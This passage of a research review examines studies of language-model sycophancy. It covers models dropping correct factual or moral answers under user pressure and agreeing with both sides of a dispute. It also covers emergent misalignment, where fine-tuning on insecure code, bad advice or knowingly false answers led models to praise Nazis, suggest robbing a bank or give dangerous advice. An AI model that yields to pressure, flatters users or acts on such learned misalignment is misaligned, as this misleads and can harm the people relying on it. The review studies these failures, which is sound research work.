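The average $A$ was 1.58 on facts and 1.04 on morals, a barely significant difference (one-sided $p=0.049$). Every model's moral $A$ was between 0.92 and 1.17. The models varied much more on facts, where three of them (both Qwen models and Llama-3.2-3B) had an $A$ below 1.

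According to the paper's text, harmful compliance was higher on morals than on facts in all nine models, but the table shows the reverse for at least two of them. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 47.1% of its correct factual answers and 38.2% of its moral ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 67.9% and 11.5%.

Kim and Flanigan also report that models with higher factual accuracy had lower harmful compliance on facts (rank correlation −0.78) and higher factual $A$ (0.82). Factual accuracy had almost no correlation with harmful compliance on morals (0.03) or with moral $A$ (−0.07). Correlations recalculated from the printed table differ somewhat, at −0.88 and 0.72 for facts and −0.13 and 0.44 for morals. With nine models, neither recalculated moral correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the overall pattern holds.

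Changing the general instructions changed how compliant models were but didn't make them more selective on moral questions. When models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, harmful compliance on moral questions rose from 37.1% to 50.7% and beneficial compliance from 36.8% to 51.0%. With longer reasoning, GPT-4o gave in to misleading expert notes on 56.0% of the moral questions it had answered correctly, compared with about 10% without reasoning. On factual questions, reasoning reduced $A$ from 1.58 to 1.18.

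Telling the models to judge independently and not to conform to outside consensus without evidence reduced compliance instead. The rates on moral questions fell to 16.3% and 17.2%. On factual questions, the instruction raised $A$ from about 1.6 to 1.95, so the models became more selective there as well as firmer.

Kim and Flanigan suggest that the contrast arises because models have something like an anchor for facts, an answer they can check a claim against. Models learn morality from human opinion, so they may treat another report of human opinion as evidence. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment can't support it until someone explains the moral accuracy figures.

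### A key that matches half the answers

The models matched the moral key 50.3% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. A model that guessed on 2,000 items would score between about 47.8% and 52.2% in 95% of cases. Eight of the nine models, including GPT-4o, scored in that range.

If the key has no connection with a model's answers, $A$ will be about 1 whatever the model does. The reasoning goes as follows:

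1. Harmful compliance concerns items where the model's first answer matches the key and the note supports the other option. The note therefore supports the option the model didn't choose.
2. Beneficial compliance concerns items where the first answer doesn't match the key and the note supports the key. With only two options, the note again supports the one the model didn't choose.
3. In both cases the model sees the same thing, a note that contradicts its first answer. The two rates can differ only because they cover different items.
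4. A key unrelated to the answers sorts the items into "right" and "wrong" at random. Both groups then contain about the same mix of firm and shaky answers, so the model abandons about the same share of each.

In symbols, let $f_i$ be the probability that a model drops its first answer to item $i$ when a note contradicts it. Then

$$A=\frac{\text{average of } f_i \text{ over items answered wrongly}}{\text{average of } f_i \text{ over items answered correctly}}$$

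and the two averages have the same expected value if the sorting is random.

Suppose a model gives 600 firm answers, of which it drops 10% under pressure, and 400 shaky ones, of which it drops 70%. Its behaviour is the same in every row of this table, and only the key changes:

| Key | First answer | Firm answers | Shaky answers | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the answers | "Right" | 300 | 200 | 34% |
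| Unrelated to the answers | "Wrong" | 300 | 200 | 34% |
| Matches 90% of firm and 60% of shaky answers | Right | 540 | 240 | 28% |
| Matches 90% of firm and 60% of shaky answers | Wrong | 60 | 160 | 54% |

The same model has an $A$ of 1.0 with one key and 1.9 with the other. The example also shows that a model can have a high $A$ on facts without being able to tell whether a note is helpful. It's enough for the model to be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

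(Strictly speaking, 50% accuracy doesn't prove that the key is unrelated to the answers. It could match most of the firm answers and few of the shaky ones. But then $A$ would be well above 1, and it isn't.)

Other results with the same test make it unlikely that accuracy was low simply because the models had no grasp of the moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the English version of ETHICS of 0.93 for commonsense morality, 0.92 for virtue and 0.77 each for duties and justice, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its 13 models include Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were at chance in Kim and Flanigan's experiment. Farid and colleagues had the models reason step by step, which may account for some of the difference. On the commonsense questions of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese test modelled on ETHICS, GPT-4o was right 94.3% of the time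 after seeing eight worked examples. The strong correlation between ETHICS scores and capability in *Safetywashing* would also be impossible if models could only guess.

Models sometimes score at chance on parts of ETHICS. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), accuracy was 0.497 on duties and 0.501 on justice. Neither figure changed, to three decimal places, however strongly the researchers altered the model's internal activity, probably because the model gave the same answer to every question in those parts. But it scored 0.71 on commonsense morality, so chance scores on some parts wouldn't alone bring a model's average over all parts down to 50%.

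Two explanations seem plausible. Kim and Flanigan may have matched labels to the wrong options when they converted the items into A/B questions. Or the models may have struggled with the new format and mostly answered with one letter, which would score 50% because the key is evenly split between A and B. The published figures don't show which is right, and either would make the moral $A$ uninformative.

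### Why the robustness checks don't help

Kim and Flanigan ran two checks on whether the moral questions were just harder or more ambiguous. In one, they looked only at answers to which a model had given a probability above 90%. Misleading notes overturned 41.2% of these moral answers and 19.3% of the factual ones, so they concluded that low confidence doesn't explain the gap.

This check concerns harmful compliance and doesn't give $A$. It also compares different kinds of answer. A confident factual answer that matches the key probably reflects accurate information in the model, but if the moral key is arbitrary, a confident moral answer that matches it is no better than one that doesn't. The gap was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared models ($p=0.078$).

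In the other check, Kim and Flanigan kept only items on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. Moral $A$ was 0.94 on these items and factual $A$ was 1.77. They take this as evidence that ambiguous items aren't responsible for the result.

The counts behind this check are the best evidence that something is wrong with the key or the format. They imply that the models agreed on about 1,350 of the 2,000 moral items, or 67%. If the nine models had answered by coin toss, they would have agreed this closely on only 18% of items, so they weren't answering at random. But their answers on the agreed items matched the key only 51% of the time (12,390 of 24,282 cases). On factual items, keeping only those the models agreed on raised the match rate from 69% to 78%, as expected if models tend to agree on what they know.

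Filtering for agreement can't correct errors in the answer key, because it selects items by the models' answers and leaves the labels unchanged. It also can't correct a tendency to answer "A", since nine models with that tendency would agree with one another.

The analysis of the models' reasoning has a similar weakness. Kim and Flanigan used GPT-4o-mini to classify 500 cases in which a model reasoned briefly and then gave up a correct answer. The model had reached the right conclusion before giving the wrong answer in 34.8% of the factual cases and 16.0% of the moral ones. They infer that social pressure enters moral reasoning earlier. But if the "right" moral answer is arbitrary, models will reach it less often anyway.

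A convincing rerun would first report accuracy for each part of ETHICS, how often each model answered "A", and the results of checking some items by hand. It would then use moral items on which models clearly score above chance, and factual items on which their accuracy and confidence are about the same as on the moral ones. If moral $A$ were still near 1 and factual $A$ well above it, the claim would stand. Kim and Flanigan could also test the argument on their existing data by randomly shuffling the factual answer key. Factual $A$ should fall to about 1, even though the models' answers would be the same.

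### Do the same models give way on both?

Even if the moral answer key is worthless, the compliance rates still measure how often models drop their first answer when a note contradicts it. Harmful and beneficial compliance together, weighted by number of items, average 34% on facts and 37% on morals, so models were almost equally easy to sway in the two domains. This average hides large differences, though, and without Llama-3.2-1B the figures are 29% and 40%.

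The same table shows whether the models that give way on facts also give way on morals. Kim and Flanigan don't report this correlation, but it can be calculated from their results:

| Measure | All nine models | Without Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, facts and morals | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| All dropped answers, facts and morals | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The correlation is either strong or almost absent, depending on whether Llama-3.2-1B is included. That model followed about 70% of the contradicting notes on facts but only about 12% on morals, which makes it look like the least reliable model on facts and one of the most steadfast on morals.

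Llama-3.2-1B's apparent steadfastness is probably not real, because it followed more than 90% of the contradicting notes on morals when it had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first. Its factual accuracy of 53.0% also suggests that it could barely do the task. A reader might reasonably exclude the model, but choosing which model to drop after seeing the results can easily produce a false pattern. Even the correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to almost 1.

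The experiment weakly supports the idea that yielding to pressure is partly a general trait. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were firm in both domains, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2-3B often gave way in both. Since all nine models are at least a generation behind today's, repeating the experiment with more and newer models would be more useful than analyzing these further.

Varying the instructions to a single model also provides some evidence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model with four personas, from objective to extremely sycophantic. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. After several rounds of pressure on TruthfulQA questions, however, the objective persona was still right 81.9% of the time and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. The most sycophantic persona also told both parties to the same quarrel that they had done nothing wrong in 62.7% of 1,591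 pairs. An instruction to please can thus make a model fail badly in both domains even when its knowledge is intact. But a persona's readiness to change factual answers didn't necessarily predict how generously it judged a user's work.

### Seventy-eight dilemmas and seventeen facts

Another study, *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), claims that models revise their moral answers in a way that is specific to morality. The researchers asked eight models to respond to 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm to others, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reminded each model of its answer, argued for a different one, and measured how the probabilities of the seven answers changed.

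Most of the models moved towards nearby positions but moved little towards distant ones. When the argument supported a position two steps away, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability of choosing that position rose by 39 percentage points on average. At three steps it rose by 11 points, and at four or more it hardly changed, although the model still became less confident in its original answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, moved more readily towards distant positions than near ones.

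Wang and Koch see a parallel with people, who tend to accept views close to their own and reject those further away. To test whether the pattern is specific to morality, Wang and Koch repeated the experiment with factual questions on four of the models. Three showed no significant effect of distance, and the fourth, Qwen-3.7-Max, didn't move its answers at all. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment.

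The factual test is too narrow to support that conclusion. It had only 17 items, a limitation that Wang and Koch acknowledge. More importantly, they started with 20 items and kept only those for which all four models already gave the correct side a probability of at least 70%. The study therefore compares factual questions the models already tended to get right with moral dilemmas chosen because people can defend either answer.

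The scale also means something different for the two kinds of question. A 4 on the promise question can reflect a considered view that the two sides are balanced, but on a question with one correct answer it can only reflect uncertainty, so there is no real middle position to argue for. A fairer comparison would include disputed empirical questions, such as how much a minimum wage rise affects employment, and moral questions that hardly anyone disputes.

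Wang and Koch's other experiments have no counterpart for factual questions, but they show how much yielding on moral questions varies between models. They planted an answer that a model hadn't preferred and attributed it to the user. GPT-4o then favoured the planted answer over its own in 44% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 11%. When they presented it as the model's own earlier answer, the figures were 91% and 13%. Results from models of GPT-4o's generation may therefore greatly overstate how easily current models yield.

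### Agreeing with both sides

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) uses paired conversations to separate flattery from opinion. A user tells the model in one conversation that cats make better pets than dogs, and in another that dogs make better pets than cats. If the model agrees with only one claim, it may be giving its own opinion, but if it agrees with both, it is going along with the user.

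Buchan tested Llama-3-8B on 25 topics, with 20 conversations for each side. The prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual chat and asked for its genuine opinion. The table counts the topics on which it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time:

| Kind of topic | Agreed with both sides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 5 of 6 | Tea is better: 100%; coffee is better: 95% |
| Other opinions | 1 of 7 | Remote work is better: 100%; office work is better: 10% |
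| Common misconceptions | 1 of 6 | Sugar is as addictive as hard drugs: 90%; it isn't: 74% |
| Settled facts | 0 of 6 | The Earth is flat: 0%; it is round: 100% |

The results only partly fit a division between facts and values. Llama-3-8B preferred books to films whichever side the user took, and it favoured vegetarianism as the healthier diet and never agreed with the opposite. Yet it agreed with both sides on sugar, which is an empirical question. The model seems to have kept its position wherever it had a settled answer, including on some matters of opinion.

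The prompt also caused much of the agreement. When Buchan repeated the test on three matters of taste without the friendly persona, agreement dropped from 93% to 5%, and it was 2% when the prompt told the model that it was an expert giving an honest assessment. The model agreed with three true statements, such as that the Earth is round, 100% of the time under every prompt. So the model's role in the conversation affected its answers on taste but not on well-known facts.

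Buchan then tried to reduce the flattery by changing the model's internal activity while it wrote. He subtracted its average activity before agreeing from its average activity before disagreeing, and added the result during new conversations. At the strength he used for the main test, agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on true statements. The intervention evidently wasn't specific to flattery, but agreement on known facts was much harder to reduce.

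Only one of Buchan's topics, whether zoos are ethical, is clearly an ethical question. It appeared in a later set of 12 topics, and the model usually agreed both that zoos are unethical and that they are ethical. The intervention reduced this agreement by only 24%, while a formula based on the other topics had predicted 72%. Agreement on ethical questions may work differently from agreement on tea and coffee, or this may just be an odd result from a single topic.

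### Settled or contested

If firmness depends on whether a model can settle a question, it should vary widely even among factual questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found this variation in much newer models. The researchers asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 200 questions with reasoning switched off. The model answered once without pressure, and the user then pushed a particular answer three times. The researchers counted how often the model had adopted that answer by the end, excluding conversations in which it had already agreed at the start.

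| Question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The puzzles give the clearest evidence, because Yang and colleagues used the same puzzles for easy and hard questions. For example, the clues might describe where people live and which pets they own, and the user might insist that the Dane has the dog. A single clue refutes this claim in the easy version, while the model has to combine several clues in the hard version. Every model accepted false claims more often in the hard version. The rate of acceptance was 48.0% when refuting the claim took 12 or 16 clues.

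Models gave way to the user mainly when they couldn't find the answer themselves. They adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could rarely solve, but in only 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve. The researchers judged whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers in other conversations about the same puzzle, so the measure doesn't depend on whether the model gave way. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned as long as they could, they solved almost all the hard puzzles and never gave way on them.

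This differs sharply from Kim and Flanigan's finding that reasoning made models more compliant. Their models were older and usually wrote only a sentence or two. Reasoning may help only if it lets a model check the claim, and two sentences are unlikely to be enough for a logic puzzle with 16 relevant clues.

Results also varied widely among questions that can't be checked, with models endorsing the user's side much less often on contested policies than on personal choices. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training, since developers teach models to stay neutral in political disputes but not to withhold support for a personal decision. The effect of this training varies widely between models. Grok-4.3 took the user's side on policies in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%.

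Supporting a personal choice may be appropriate, because people are entitled to make many decisions for themselves, so the 77.0% for personal choices isn't necessarily a failure rate. But the choices concerned mental health. Models offered crisis resources in 303 conversations, and in 53 of those they also endorsed what the user wanted to do. Longer reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 5's endorsements from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

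A simple division between facts and values explains these results poorly. Rates of yielding ranged from 1% to almost 50% on factual questions and from 13% to 77% on questions of value. Yang and colleagues found that the type of question predicted yielding far better than the model or the user's tactics did, but their types combine subject, difficulty and training. A question can also be unsettled in two senses. A hard logic puzzle is unsettled only for a model that can't solve it, since nobody who had worked out the answer would dispute it, while a question about zoos is unsettled because informed people disagree.

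The case that would best separate the two explanations is almost missing from this research:

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | Models rarely give way | Models often give way, especially if they can't check the answer |
| **Moral** | Hardly tested | Varies with the model, the prompt and its training |

Yang and colleagues included only five moral scenarios and don't report a separate rate for them. Wang and Koch deliberately chose dilemmas without an agreed answer. None of these studies reliably measures whether a model under pressure would keep its answer that torturing a cat for fun is wrong as firmly as its answer that the Earth is round.

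If a model's firmness depends on whether a question is factual or moral, it should give way more often on the moral question about the cat than on the shape of the Earth, even when it starts out equally confident about both. If firmness depends on whether the question is settled, the model should be about equally firm on both and less firm on zoos and difficult puzzles. The earlier finding that moral verdicts change less under rewording in clear cases than in ambiguous ones favours the second prediction, but rewording a question is not the same as pressure from a user. A corrected version of Kim and Flanigan's experiment could test the predictions directly, because many of the commonsense items in ETHICS describe acts that almost everyone condemns.

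## Training a model on false answers: what happens to its values

The pressure experiments changed only what a model read. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so researchers can train it to give worse factual answers and check whether its values change too, which they often do. After training on bad car-repair advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Training another model on wrong answers to school arithmetic has had a similar effect.

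The latest evidence suggests that training a model on false statements damages its values most when the model still represents those statements as false. If so, training a model to be insincere is more dangerous to its values than giving it false beliefs. But this evidence comes mainly from one paper on a few models.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. Afterwards, GPT-4o also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment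 means goals or behaviour that conflict with what people want from an AI system, and they called it emergent because it went far beyond anything in the training examples.

The effect didn't appear after training on secure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it also didn't appear when the answers contained insecure code but the requests presented it as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant that gives it. Insecure code suggests ill will if the assistant puts it in someone's program without telling them, but not if they asked for it for a lesson.

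The misaligned models also became less accurate on factual questions. Dubiński and colleagues report that their accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA was 47.4%, lower than the original model's. Training on faulty programming answers therefore reduced both factual and ethical reliability.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it tended to be more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size). The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented both the misalignment and the loss of truthfulness, and reduced task performance by less than 10%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, all four models became misaligned on each of three datasets. Differences in the datasets and in the standard for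 "consistent" probably explain part of the disagreement.

### How researchers score it

The usual test has eight open questions, including how to make a quick buck, what the model would wish for, and what it thinks about gender roles. Researchers collect 100 answers to each question and have GPT-4o rate them for alignment and coherence. They discard the incoherent answers and report the share of the rest that are misaligned. On the money question, suggesting freelance work would count as aligned and suggesting a Ponzi scheme as misaligned.

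This score measures moral propensity, not moral knowledge.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual test because the misalignment rates depend on a few questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for a misaligned answer. A loss of ability can also look like bad values on the test. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the most informative comparisons are between models that the same researchers trained and scored in the same way.

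Standard tests of a model's factual accuracy and values can also miss the problem entirely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its TruthfulQA accuracy was as good as before. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than just bored, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

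### Bad advice in eight fields

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong answer and an obviously wrong answer to each question. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

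Their test used 44 prompts and a stricter definition of misalignment, which required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Expressing a desire for more power, for example, didn't count. Training on each set of wrong answers still caused a similar, substantial degree of misalignment. The model that suggested robbing a bank also proposed counterfeiting money. Training on the correct answers caused no misalignment.

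A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. In that case the model wrote the answers itself and received only a number as a reward, so it couldn't have picked up malicious wording from examples.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that controlled misalignment. The most powerful seems to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the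 misaligned models behave better.

Language models learn to imitate many kinds of writer, so training one to give bad advice may make it more likely to imitate a character who gives bad advice and behaves badly in other ways too. After o3-mini was trained on wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy persona", which fits this explanation.

Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least as far as their test showed. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can remain hidden. Even after training on 10,000 good examples, their model gave misaligned answers ten times as often when the prompt resembled a coding task as when it did not, although the rate was only 0.41%.

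### Flawed mathematics and wrong trivia

Bad medical or legal advice can hurt someone, so these results might occur because the advice is harmful rather than because it is false. Training on wrong answers that hurt nobody is a better test of whether falsehood alone has this effect.

Runjin Chen and colleagues ran such a test in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait, then use it to monitor or change the model's character. In typical descriptions given in *Steering at the Source* (2026), an "evil" model tries to harm and manipulate people out of malice, and a "hallucinating" one makes up facts to seem more knowledgeable.

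When Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with invalid solutions, it became more inclined to evil in this sense. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) built on that observation.

Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. They collected 6,000 of its wrong answers and fine-tuned models on them, keeping the same instruction in the prompt. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Researchers hope that, because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, the model won't learn to behave badly in general.

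It worked as long as the instruction was absent from later conversations. When the researchers put the instruction back, the models gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with trivia, even though it told them to be helpful about everything else:

| Model | Where the wrong answers came from | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
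| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning removed before training | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

(The DeepSeek models had a longer instruction, which described the wrong answers as a kind of game.)

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helps because it gives an innocent motive, for example that the user wants an incorrect answer. That can explain only part of the drop, since most of it occurred without any reasoning in the training data.

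### Five levels of wrongness

Nobody would train an assistant on obvious lies by accident. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know whether smaller errors are also dangerous, and whether the effect depends on how strongly the model disbelieves them. They chose four harmless subjects (school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports) and prepared the training data in four steps:

1. A model wrote a confident wrong answer to each question.
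2. It rewrote the answer three times, making it more wrong each time.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels.
4. They removed the instructions that had asked for wrong answers, leaving only the questions and answers.

In one arithmetic problem, the correct answer is 90% of half of 240, which is 108. A level 1 answer showed the correct working but gave the result as 110. A level 5 answer used 10% of 480 instead, and gave the result as 240 rather than 48.

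The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026, on each level in each subject, and trained other copies on correct answers. They tested all the copies on Betley and colleagues' questions and on a second set associated with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In arithmetic, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The other subjects showed the same pattern. The less the original model had believed the wrong answers, the more misaligned the trained copy became, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on AISI's. The researchers measured belief by the probability the original model gave to each answer when it was offered the correct one alongside wrong ones.

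Each correlation compares only about five levels, and with five points a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Four subjects show the same pattern, though, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The rating of wrongness is a bigger concern, at least for trivia. In examples from a smaller Qwen model, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid counts as level 1 and placing it in London counts as level 3, but it's hard to see why London is more wrong. The level 5 answer, that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico, is clearly different from both.

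The training did more than make the model less capable. Its MMLU scores fell slightly after some of the trivia training, but the loss didn't grow with the level of wrongness. When choosing from a list, the model still gave the true answers a higher probability than the false ones it now wrote in its own words. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this mismatch internal inconsistency and suspect it causes the misalignment.

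The model's persona vectors also shifted. Of the eight traits, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased the most, and they increased more at higher levels of wrongness. These are traits one would expect in someone who confidently says things they don't believe.

### One false fact at a time

The researchers then tried something closer to ordinary practice. Developers sometimes update a model by training it on a changed fact, and the update contradicts what the model learned before. To imitate this, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly knew, including the result of the Brexit referendum and which ocean is the largest. For each, they had a model answer everyday questions under three different instructions:

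| Training set | Instruction for writing the answers, in the Brexit case |
|---|---|
| True | Britain voted to leave, and you know this with complete confidence. |
| Instructed falsehood | Answer incorrectly, based on the false claim that Remain won, and never admit that the claim is false. |
| Immersive falsehood | A description of a world in which Remain won, and of what followed. You know this to be true. |

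The questions didn't presuppose either outcome. In one, a person planning a weekend trip from London to Paris asks what to arrange beforehand. As before, the researchers removed the instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

After training, every model stated the false version. To find out whether it still represented the true one, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to a model's internal activity so that it separates true statements from false ones. Their measure of surviving belief is

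$$m=\frac{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ is the probe's average score for statements of the true fact, $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ is its average for the false version, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated text. Suppose the average scores are 2.0 for "Leave won" and 0.5 for "Remain won", and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Then $m$ is 3, and the model still represents the truth as more credible than the false answer it gives. If $m$ is negative, the model represents the false version as more credible.

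Among models trained on instructed falsehoods, the more a model still believed the truth after training, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. Because these figures rest on only a dozen facts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.85 to 0.99 on Betley's questions and from about 0.3 to 0.95 on AISI's.

The immersive falsehoods did less damage for 11 of the 12 facts. On Betley's questions alone, they did less damage for all 12, while on AISI's the two versions tied for the mitochondria fact. Models trained on the immersive falsehoods mostly came to represent the false version as true. The two kinds of training differed most for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost not at all for some recent news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Perhaps the textbook facts were more firmly established in the model, so it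 took a whole story to dislodge them.

Other kinds of bad behaviour didn't follow the same pattern. For two of the facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how willing the models were to help with harmful requests. Compared with training on the truth, training on the instructed falsehood about Brexit increased willingness (0.042 against 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1), but training on the one about Germany's cannabis law reduced it (0.018 against 0.038). All these scores are very low. A model can therefore give more misaligned answers to open questions without becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

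A developer would have trouble spotting the dangerous data in advance. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any of the false sets, but at least three quarters of the bad medical and financial advice. A travel plan that assumes Britain is still in the European Union, for example, contains nothing harmful to flag.

### False beliefs and insincere statements

These results support the distinction, which the MASK benchmark also draws, between holding a false belief and asserting something one believes is false. Mistakenly thinking that Remain won the Brexit referendum is no reason to distrust someone's moral advice, but telling people so while knowing that Leave won is a fault of character, and it wouldn't be surprising if the person had others.

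"Belief" here is shorthand for what a probe or a probability shows about a model. A model can have beliefs in this sense without having convictions the way a person does.

Training on false answers seems to damage a model's values when the model represents the answers as false and has no innocent explanation for giving them. Knowing that an answer is false can't be enough, since an actor knowingly says false things without lying. The models in the trivia experiment had an innocent reason for their wrong answers, and they behaved well when the instruction was absent. In the original insecure code experiment, the code did no visible damage if the user had asked for it.

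This fits the idea that a model picks up a character from its training examples. A small arithmetic slip could come from a careless but honest person. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico could hardly be an honest mistake, so it is better evidence of somebody who doesn't care about the truth. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a related case in which training on outdated bird names unexpectedly shifted a model's identity. Those names are evidence about who would use them, even though they aren't lies.

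### Weak points in the evidence

The character explanation is also a problem for Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' argument, because it doesn't require the model to disbelieve the answers. Making an answer more absurd lowers the model's belief in it, but also makes it look more deliberate. The instructed and immersive falsehoods differ in style as well as in how much the model believes them. A simple program that counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time, although it did little better than chance on a fact it hadn't seen before. The instructed answers also scored higher on the persona vector for sycophancy for all seven facts checked. The model may have learned from such traces of the instruction rather than from a conflict with its beliefs.

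Researchers could separate the two explanations by first getting one copy of a model to believe a false claim, then training that copy and an ordinary one on the same answers. If disbelief is the cause, only the ordinary copy should become badly misaligned.

The relationship between misalignment and the probe's measure of belief differed between the two experiments. In the single-fact experiment, models became more misaligned the more clearly the probe separated the truth from the falsehood. In the experiment with five levels, the probe separated them less clearly as the answers got more wrong, yet misalignment still increased. Only the multiple-choice probabilities showed that the model still preferred the truth. Both experiments found some kind of contradiction in misaligned models, but in different places.

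Even when surviving belief was the same, immersive falsehoods caused less misalignment than instructed ones, so belief can't explain the whole difference. Pluto is also an exception, with more misalignment than surviving belief predicts. The paper reports the correlation of 0.96 twice and says in one of those places that it excludes Pluto, so the correlation across all 12 facts may be weaker. Pluto may be an exception because astronomers classified it as a planet until 2006. A model has therefore read a lot of text supporting each answer, which may make a probe less accurate.

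Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested only two model families, Qwen and Gemma, without step-by-step reasoning. They used only one training method, LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. It is unclear whether other methods would implant beliefs more deeply and therefore do less harm.

It also isn't clear that ordinary updates are risky. Many of them cover events that happened after the model's original training, which the researchers excluded because the model had no belief about them to overturn. The results are more relevant to facts that have changed since the model learned them, such as who holds an office.

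### Subtle errors and obvious ones

Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the pattern in *Knowingly Wrong*. In their experiments with GPT-4o, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The scoring may account for some of this. Wang and colleagues' grader classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced them with new ones. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave absurd answers more often. If another grader would have called some of those answers misaligned, the published figures understate how much misalignment obvious errors cause.

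The two studies may also cover different ranges of disbelief in the false answers. GPT-4o wrote the subtle errors on request, so it could presumably recognise them. If it firmly disbelieved both kinds of advice, we would expect about the same misalignment from each, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found. The mildest errors in *Knowingly Wrong* include almost-right answers that a model might well accept. Measuring GPT-4o's belief in the advice would test this explanation.

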